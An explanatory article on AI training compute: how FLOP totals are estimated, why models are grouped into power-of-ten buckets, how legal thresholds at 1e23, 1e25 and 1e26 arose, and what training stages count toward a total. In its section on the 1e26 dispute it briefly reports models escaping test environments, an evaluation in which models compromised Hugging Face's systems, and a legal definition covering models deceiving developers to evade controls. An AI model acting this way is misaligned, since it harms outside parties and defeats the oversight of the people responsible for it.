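# Sorting AI models by training compute in powers of ten, and what to do when the figure is unknown

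## Training compute and why it is compared in powers of ten

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training an AI model. It is a rough measure of a model's size, because training takes more operations when the model is larger or learns from more data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 314,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 FLOP to train. This is usually written as 3.14e23, where e23 means "times 10 to the power 23". People mostly compare models by how many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, separate their training compute.

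FLOP measures a number of operations, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats the count as a stock (an accumulated amount) and the speed as a flow (a rate). Chip makers advertise speed. The count is the speed the chips actually reached multiplied by the time they ran.

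*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64e19 FLOP, so the total is 3.14e23 FLOP. That total would be the same whether the model trained for a little over 36 days on a cluster running at 100 petaflops per second or for under four days on one ten times as fast.

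### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A parameter, also called a weight, is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, usually a word or a piece of one. Training compute depends mostly on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For every token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, then about twice as many operations to work out how each parameter should change. The total is about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14e23 FLOP. OpenAI's calculation left out one part of the model, the attention operation, on the grounds that it typically uses less than 10% of the total compute.

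The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute, because tokens count just as much. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two models from the laboratory DeepMind with almost equal training compute, Gopher at 5.46e23 FLOP and Chinchilla at 5.63e23. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla only 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. The gap between parameter count and compute has widened since. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.7e24 FLOP. That is more than five times the compute of GPT-3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, because Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens.

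Training happens in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model massive amounts of varied data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward may depend on human preferences or on whether an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and programming. Every stage uses compute, but a published figure may not cover them all.

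After training, a developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them private, which makes it closed. Developers usually sell access to closed models through an online service. The distinction matters for compute because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, whereas outsiders depend on what the developer discloses about a closed model. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from September 2026.

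### Epoch AI's database

Most public discussion of training compute draws on one source, a free database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. It covers more than 3,700 models, from the 1950s to the present, and records each model's developer, publication date, parameters, training data and training compute where these are known. Epoch AI first assembled the data for the report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. An automated search now looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. The institute aims to enter major models within two weeks of release but does not claim that its list is exhaustive.

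When a developer has published a compute figure, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, its staff try to estimate one from the model's design, the hardware or, failing those, the model's test scores. Each entry includes notes on how they arrived at the number, so readers can tell whether it is the developer's own figure or an outside estimate.

The database also classes some models as "notable", "frontier" or "large-scale". Under the definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a notable model improved on the state of the art, was widely cited, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost more than a million dollars to train. There were 1,102 notable models in early December 2026, and about half had no compute figure. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and "large-scale" if it took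 more than 1e23 FLOP to train. Only the frontier threshold rises as developers train larger models.

According to Epoch AI, the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and the UK government both cite its research. The statistics website Our World in Data charts the compute figures for general readers. Forecasters also use them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, and starts from Epoch AI's estimate for the largest model of the time. Because many publications use the same data, two that agree on a model's compute may both have copied it from the same entry. If so, their agreement is no extra evidence that the number is right.

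### A ladder of model sizes

The models below give a sense of the scale. Epoch AI estimated three of the six figures, including the two largest.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14e23 | 1 | Developer's calculation |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 8 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
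| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 67 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 120 | Developer's statement |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 1,500 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4e26 | 3,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |

The figure for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, is easy to check. Meta published the total, 3.8e25 FLOP, along with the parameter count of 405 billion and the token count of 15.6 trillion, and multiplying six FLOP by both counts gives the same total. There are no comparable figures for GPT-4. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of entries from Epoch AI's database, describes the GPT-4 figure of 2.1e25 as a rough estimate based on much less information than most others, with a 90% range from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, a more than fivefold difference. Epoch AI had more information about Grok-3: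 the training time on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and statements by xAI comparing the model with its predecessor.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest training compute estimate of any model in the database in December 2026. The largest known run before it was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimated that a much smaller run, of 1e23 FLOP, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. The first models to pass 1e23 FLOP were two systems that played the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017.

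A newer model does not always use more training compute than an older one. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this to market pressure, because scaling up further would have taken OpenAI more time. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and its estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

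On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1e23 to 1e24 is as long as the step from 1e25 to 1e26. Charts of training compute almost need such a scale because the values vary so widely. The smallest model in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a version of Google's LaMDA with 2.1 million parameters, took 3.3e18 FLOP to train, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 300 million times as much. On a one-metre linear scale running from zero to GPT-6 Astra, Grok-3 would be near the middle, GPT-4 about two centimetres from zero, GPT-3 a third of a millimetre from zero, and the small LaMDA model a few millionths of a millimetre from zero. On a scale marked in powers of ten, GPT-3 falls at 23.5, GPT-4 at 25.3, Grok-3 at 26.7 and GPT-6 Astra at just under 27, so all four are easy to read.

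Training compute has also grown exponentially. Our World in Data estimates that compute for notable models has increased roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 19 months. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but on an ordinary chart it appears as a curve on which the last few models dwarf all earlier ones, whatever year the chart ends.

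Capability also tends to follow ratios of compute, so the reasons for using powers of ten go beyond convenience. "Scaling laws" are regularities that researchers have found between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. According to the trade publication R&D World, they hold that performance improves "predictably and log-linearly" with compute, parameters and data. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of about the same size. Going from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP takes an extra 9e23, and going from 1e25 to 1e26 takes a hundred times that amount for a broadly similar gain. An additional 1e24 FLOP would quadruple the training compute of a model of GPT-3's size, but would increase Grok-3's by only about 0.2%, which is probably too little to notice.

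Subtracting one model's training compute from another's can therefore be very misleading. GPT-6 Astra used about 4.8e26 FLOP more than Grok-3, and GPT-4 used only 2.1e25 FLOP more than GPT-3, so the first gap is more than twenty times as large. But GPT-6 Astra used only twice as much compute as Grok-3, while GPT-4 used 67 times as much as GPT-3. If capability depended on compute alone, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be expected to bring a much larger improvement.

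A model's test scores depend on more than its training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, scaling laws can predict how scores improve when a developer scales up a single family of models. Across families that differ in design or data, scores are still correlated with compute but are less predictable from it. Because a test has a lowest and a highest possible score, Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves, which flatten at both ends. The relation also shifts over time as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Still, as a rule of thumb, a tenfold difference in compute is usually worth knowing about, while a difference of a few per cent rarely is.

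The criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, call for compute to only one significant figure, so "3e23" would be enough for GPT-3. Lawmakers have also used round thresholds. Rahman and colleagues noted in 2024 that both the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI then in force tied reporting requirements to amounts of training compute.

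Few exact training compute figures exist for the leading models, so people often sort models into buckets that usually span a factor of ten, such as 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. These rough buckets are easier to compare across models than uncertain estimates, and easier to write into a rule.

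## How a compute figure is assigned to a bucket

The base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, rounded down to a whole number k, determines its bucket, which runs from 10^k up to, but not including, 10^(k+1). GPT-3 was trained with 3.14e23 FLOP, which has a logarithm of 23.50, so k is 23 and the model falls between 1e23 and 1e24. In scientific notation, k is the number after the "e", as long as the number before it is at least 1 and less than 10. A figure written as 31.4e22 has to be converted to 3.14e23 first.

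Rounding the base-10 logarithm to the nearest whole number would put many models in the wrong bucket. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, which has a logarithm of 25.58. That rounds to 26, so the model would count as having reached 1e26 FLOP, although it used well under half that amount.

The rule could produce a bucket for every power of ten, but separate buckets at 1e18 and 1e19 would add little to a table of current language models, so the lowest and highest buckets are open-ended. Models with a k of 22 or less go into "below 1e23", and those with a k of 26 or more go into "above 1e26". A sixth entry, "unknown", holds models for which nobody has published or estimated a figure. It isn't ranked with the others because it describes what people know about a model, not how large the model is.

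| Entry | Training compute, C | k | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | C < 1e23 | 22 or less | Smallest LaMDA model (3.3e18) |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | 1e23 ≤ C < 1e24 | 23 | GPT-3 (3.14e23), Chinchilla (5.63e23) |
| 1e24 to 1e25 | 1e24 ≤ C < 1e25 | 24 | Qwen3-8B (1.7e24), PaLM (2.5e24) |
| 1e25 to 1e26 | 1e25 ≤ C < 1e26 | 25 | GPT-4 (2.1e25), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25) |
| Above 1e26 | C ≥ 1e26 | 26 or more | Grok-3 (4.6e26), GPT-6 Astra (9.4e26) |
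| Unknown | No figure | None | Closed models with no published or estimated figure |

### A figure exactly on an edge

Each bucket includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one, because the logarithm of the compute figure is rounded down. The logarithm of 1e25 is exactly 25, so 1e25 belongs in "1e25 to 1e26", not "1e24 to 1e25". Likewise, "above 1e26" means "1e26 or more".

Laws that use these edges generally apply only to compute "greater than" the stated amount. A model trained with exactly 1e26 FLOP would therefore be in the table's top bucket but outside California's legal definition of a frontier model. This difference hardly matters for exact counts, because no real training run will use exactly 1e26 FLOP.

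Rounded figures often fall on the edge between two buckets, so the rule for edge values matters more for them. To one significant figure, "1e25" can stand for anything from 9.5e24 to 1.5e25. About nine tenths of that range lies above the edge, so the upper bucket is usually the right one. The unrounded figure is better for checking whether a model has crossed a legal threshold.

Software can also put a figure that falls exactly on an edge in the wrong bucket. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers cannot hold 1e23 exactly and stores 99,999,999,999,999,991,611,392 instead. A program that compares this value with the exact whole number will put the model in "below 1e23". Reading the exponent from the written figure avoids the problem.

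### Where the edges come from

Legal rules lie behind the edges at 1e23, 1e25 and 1e26. The 1e24 edge simply continues the steps of ten between them.

| Edge | Rule | Wording | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | "training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP" | One sign that a model is "general-purpose" |
| 1e25 | EU AI Act, Article 51, 2024 | training computation "is greater than 10^25" | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
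| 1e26 | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Reports to the federal government |
| 1e26 | California SB 53, 2025 | "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| 1e26 | New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | "greater than 10^26 computational operations" | The model is a "frontier model" if its compute also cost over $100 million |

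The European Commission's threshold of 1e23 FLOP is only indicative. It applies to models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the definition if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The Commission chose 1e23 because it is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Training GPT-3 took about three times the threshold.

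Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. When EU negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, GPT-4's training compute was about twice the threshold and PaLM's was a quarter of it.

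President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold ten times higher, at 1e26 operations. GPT-4 had used only about a fifth of that, so the threshold was aimed at future models. The order also set a threshold of 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used more than four times the main threshold.

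By then California legislators had used 1e26 in a first bill, SB 1047, which combined it with a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. It also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model. For these, the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* required a cost of more than $10 million and set the compute threshold at three times 1e25 until 2027, when a state agency would start setting it. Legislators have therefore at least considered an edge that is not a power of ten.

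Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), repeats the executive order's phrase about computing power almost word for word. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, "at least as much computing power" as would meet the definition of a frontier model, which again means more than 1e26. Because the definition includes intended use, a developer can come under the law when it starts a training run, before there is a finished model to put in a bucket.

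New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states. State and international rules still diverge on four points, including the size of the models covered, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS.

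### The dispute over 1e26

California set a high threshold in SB 53 because the legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings at the start of the law. The legislature also accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded the law, called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

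Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers of models requiring "more than 10^25 training FLOP" if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says it expects the rule to change again because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

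Lowering the threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP would bring in models the size of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but the money tests in Anthropic's proposal would keep the number of companies small. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies covered. The proposal is narrower than California's SB 53 in one respect, because a developer that met neither money test would have no duties, even if it trained a model with 1e27 FLOP. Under SB 53, any developer above 1e26 must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Developers with revenue of more than $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

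A break-in in the summer of 2026 made the dispute more urgent. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran a security evaluation without sufficient safeguards to stop its models from compromising the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models for download. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said that was a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, *Fortune* reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

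It would be easy to blame the 1e26 line for this gap, but the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" could exclude such a hack whatever the model's size. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
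- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injured nobody, did modest damage and didn't involve deceiving the developer would meet none of these conditions. Lowering the threshold to 1e25 would not change that. Anthropic's proposed definition is a little wider, since the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, but it would also leave out many attacks on other companies' computers.

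The compute line does determine whether developers must report incidents involving smaller models. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving its models below 1e26. A company that has never trained or begun to train a model above the line has no reporting duty. Matias and Zhang argue that independent incident reporting is urgently needed for models below the line. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. A model that runs locally, such as Qwen3-8B, can be well below even Anthropic's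 proposed line.

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, responded to the incidents by recommending expanded incident reporting and baseline standards for "all AI companies", according to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The summary refers to dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Taken literally, a standard for all companies needs no compute threshold, although lawmakers could still reserve heavier duties for the largest models. The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

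The 1e26 figure is also due for a separate review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can usually tell in advance whether a compute threshold will cover them, because they plan the size of a large run before starting it. Compute is harder for outsiders to verify. For example, the 90% range for GPT-4, from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, includes values both below and above 1e25. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California must make in implementing SB 53.

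SB 27, a bill introduced in the California legislature in December 2026, would restrict developers that have trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the analysis, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Like Anthropic, the bill's drafters combine a lower compute threshold with a financial test, so the threshold alone is a poor guide to how many companies a rule would cover.

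### What a bucket hides

Two models in the same bucket can differ almost tenfold in training compute (1.0e25 and 9.9e25 FLOP, for example), while two in neighboring buckets can differ by only about 1% (9.9e24 and 1.0e25 FLOP). A reader who sees only the bucket labels would think the second pair was further apart than the first.

If two models' compute differs by a factor r of less than ten, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the probability that a bucket edge separates them is the base-10 logarithm of r. This probability is 30% for a twofold difference and 70% for a fivefold one, so two models whose compute differs fivefold will still share a full-decade bucket 30% of the time.

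Open-ended buckets can contain much larger gaps. The "below 1e23" bucket includes both the smallest LaMDA model and models just short of 1e23, which used about 30,000 times as much compute. The "above 1e26" bucket groups a model at 1.1e26 with GPT-6 Astra at 9.4e26, which is 8.5 times as much, and would also include a future model at 1e28.

The scheme therefore needs an edge at 1e27. This would limit the difference within the bucket below it to a factor of ten, although 1.1e26 and 9.4e26 would still share that bucket. It would also separate the models in that bucket from the next generation, which would need only about 6% more compute than GPT-6 Astra to reach 1e27. Adding the edge early is easier than adding it late, because splitting a bucket requires the original figures and merging two does not.

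Statisticians have long objected to cutting continuous measurements into groups. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a 2006 article by Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston in the medical journal BMJ, examined the common practice of dividing patients into two groups, such as "high" and "low" blood pressure. Altman and Royston wrote that splitting at the median reduces the power to detect a relationship by as much as throwing away a third of the data would. It also treats people just either side of the cut as very different when they are very similar, and it can hide a relationship that is not a straight line.

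Royston, Altman and Willi Sauerbrei developed the case the same year in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression: a bad idea*, using a clinical trial in liver disease as their main example. They warned of "residual confounding", which arises when a researcher adjusts for a group label but not for differences within the group. A study comparing two design choices among models in the 1e25 to 1e26 bucket could have this problem, since the models with one design might have used several times as much compute as those with the other. They also found that choosing the cut that gives the strongest result in the data leads to serious bias, and fixed powers of ten avoid that bias because they are not chosen to fit the results.

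Altman and Royston's objection applies most strongly to a single legal threshold, which divides models into two groups. They acknowledged that the loss of information can be small with four or five groups, and the six-entry scheme has five apart from "unknown". In a rough calculation, if models are spread evenly within a bucket one order of magnitude wide, the variance of their logarithms is 1/12, or about 0.08. If the logarithms of the full set of models have a variance of one, replacing each figure with the middle of its bucket discards about 8% of the variation, compared with about 36% when a bell-shaped distribution is split at its median. Open-ended buckets lose more than closed ones, so 8% is a minimum for the whole scheme.

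The usual argument for buckets is that they don't overstate the precision of uncertain figures. The figure of 2.1e25 for GPT-4 looks exact to two digits, although it is a rough estimate. A reader who sees "1e25 to 1e26" is less likely to attach meaning to the difference between 2.1e25 and 2.3e25. This is a good reason to use buckets in a summary table or a public chart, where readers may never see the notes behind a figure.

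Uncertainty is a poor reason to use buckets in a calculation, because rounding an uncertain figure adds a new error to the old one. If the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the estimate's 90% range implies a standard deviation of about 0.22. Replacing a figure with the middle of a full-decade bucket typically introduces a larger error, of about 0.29. A bucket can also give false certainty. "1e25 to 1e26" excludes the possibility that GPT-4 used less than 1e25, which the estimate's range includes. A database should therefore store the figure and its range, and produce the bucket only for display.

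### Whole or half powers of ten

Narrower buckets lose less information. Half-decade buckets split each factor of ten into two equal steps on the logarithmic scale, with an extra edge at the square root of ten, or about 3.16, times the lower edge. The bucket is the base-10 logarithm of the compute figure doubled, rounded down, and then halved. GPT-4, with a logarithm of 25.32, goes in bucket 25.0, and Llama 3.1 405B, with 25.58, goes in bucket 25.5.

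| | Full decade | Half decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of upper to lower edge | 10 | 3.16 |
| Closed buckets between 1e23 and 1e27 | 4 | 8 |
| Largest error if the middle of the bucket stands for the model | 3.16 times | 1.78 times |
| Chance that an edge separates models a factor of two apart | 30% | 60% |
| Buckets that the 90% range for GPT-4 touches | 2 | 3 |

Half-decade buckets would separate the models at 1.1e26 and 9.4e26 that share the top bucket, but also GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama used less than twice as much compute. Whether that is an improvement depends on how precise the figures are. Meta published the figure for Llama, so its half-decade is secure. Epoch AI grades its most trusted estimates as accurate to within a factor of about three, which is close to the 3.16-fold distance from the middle of a full-decade bucket to either edge. Half-decade labels would suggest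 more precision than most of those estimates have.

Full decades are the better default for a table that mixes published figures with outside estimates. Half-decades suit a set of models with reliable figures, such as a single developer's training runs. Both bucket sizes can be used together, because the two half-decade buckets within each decade merge into one full-decade bucket.

Anyone who uses half-decades has to say where the middle edge lies. Many people would round it from 3.16 to 3, which is easier to remember and matches the threshold for fine-tuned models in SB 1047. The choice affects GPT-3, which at 3.14e23 falls in the lower half of its decade if the edge is 3.16e23 and in the upper half if it is 3e23.

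## What is counted in the total

Two people can correctly report different training compute for the same model if they count different things. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning phase of training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 1e23 FLOP. Nvidia built that model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had already taken 3.8e25 FLOP to train. Counting only the reasoning phase puts the model at the bottom edge of the 1e23 to 1e24 bucket, while including Meta's training puts it two buckets higher.

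Most differences are smaller. Counting an extra item that adds 1% to the total moves about one model in 230 up a bucket, and an item that adds 20% moves about one in 13. These figures come from the same logarithm rule that gives the chance of a bucket edge separating two models.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Leaving out everything after pretraining therefore rarely changed a model's bucket. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives an educated guess of 3.5e23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B's supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), about 1% of its pretraining compute.

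Reasoning models have made this choice matter more. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing at that rate once it takes up a large part of a developer's chips. But even if it only matched pretraining compute, leaving it out would halve the total.

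People who agree to count reinforcement learning may still disagree about what it includes. The model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and generating them can take far more compute than the learning. For AlphaGo Zero, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move of self-play took 5.4e13 FLOP and training on that move took 1e11. Without the self-play, the total would be more than 500 times smaller, and AlphaGo Zero would not have been among the first models to pass 1e23. Erben and colleagues include the self-play because the moves depended on the model's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The same argument applies to a language model that learns from its own answers.

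How a developer splits chip time between pretraining and reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how it splits FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating answers uses the chips less efficiently. At the middle of both ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning adds half as many FLOP as an hour of pretraining. At those rates, a developer that split its chip time equally would use only a third of its FLOP for reinforcement learning.

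### Base models and successive releases

Developers often build several releases on one pretrained base model. Counting only the new training understates the compute behind each release, because each depends on the whole base run. Including the base run in every release's total fixes this, but adding those totals together then counts the base run more than once. Suppose a developer uses 5e25 FLOP on a base model and 1e25 on each of three separate releases. Each release has a total of 6e25, and the developer has used 8e25 in all. Adding the three totals would give 1.8e26, which is one bucket too high.

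The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of these releases as one model. That model begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes anything the developer does to it afterwards, even after release. A model can therefore be below a threshold at release and cross it later through further training, so developers have to keep monitoring the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a different way to reduce paperwork in its *Issue Brief*. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

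Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and legally responsible for it, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3e24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3e22 for any other general-purpose model. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reasoning phase took about 1e23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, which is about 1.3e25. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025. The rule only assigns legal duties, and the modified model's total still includes the original training compute.

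California's SB 53 also separates a model's size from its developer's duties. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (quoted from AGORA's copy). But a developer becomes a "frontier developer" only through its own compute, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's 2e26 model seems to have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

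### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating it took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count this compute in the total for the model trained on the data.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. As a result, two developers can train on the same text and have different totals if one of them did so before the text became public. A developer could also lower its total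 by publishing its synthetic data.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that developers can reuse. They argued that such data is like human-written text, which one training run can use as easily as another, and that it is hard to check whether a dataset contains synthetic data or which model produced it. They also wanted to treat companies that generate data the same as companies that buy it. These are good practical arguments, especially for outsiders, who can rarely see how much data a developer generated and discarded. But the preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, as Erben and colleagues acknowledged, so the Commission had little room to leave it out.

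Distillation raises a similar problem. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth.

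The total compute behind a distilled student model includes training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training. This avoids counting the same run again for every student, but it also means that readers can infer little from a student's bucket about how much compute contributed to its abilities. The Commission's guidelines do not mention running the teacher during distillation. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests that running the teacher should count, and Erben and colleagues would include it explicitly.

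Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two of which go to making the prediction. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and processes every training token, running it takes 20 FLOP for every six spent on training the student. Including the teacher's compute would multiply the student's total by 4.3, which would move the student up a bucket about 64% of the time.

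Other supporting models may add less to the total. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues calculated that this stage took about 5e20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, even including the compute used by a second, reference model. The original training took 4e25 FLOP. The European Commission also exempts the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects to leaving them out of compute rules, because the quality of their scores directly affects what the main model learns.

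### Failed runs and experiments

A developer usually runs many experiments before it trains the model it releases. The European Commission leaves out exploratory research, failed attempts at generating data, and other compute that improves a model only through lessons people learned. It also leaves out evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues take the same view and compare such experiments to earlier research that any developer can draw on.

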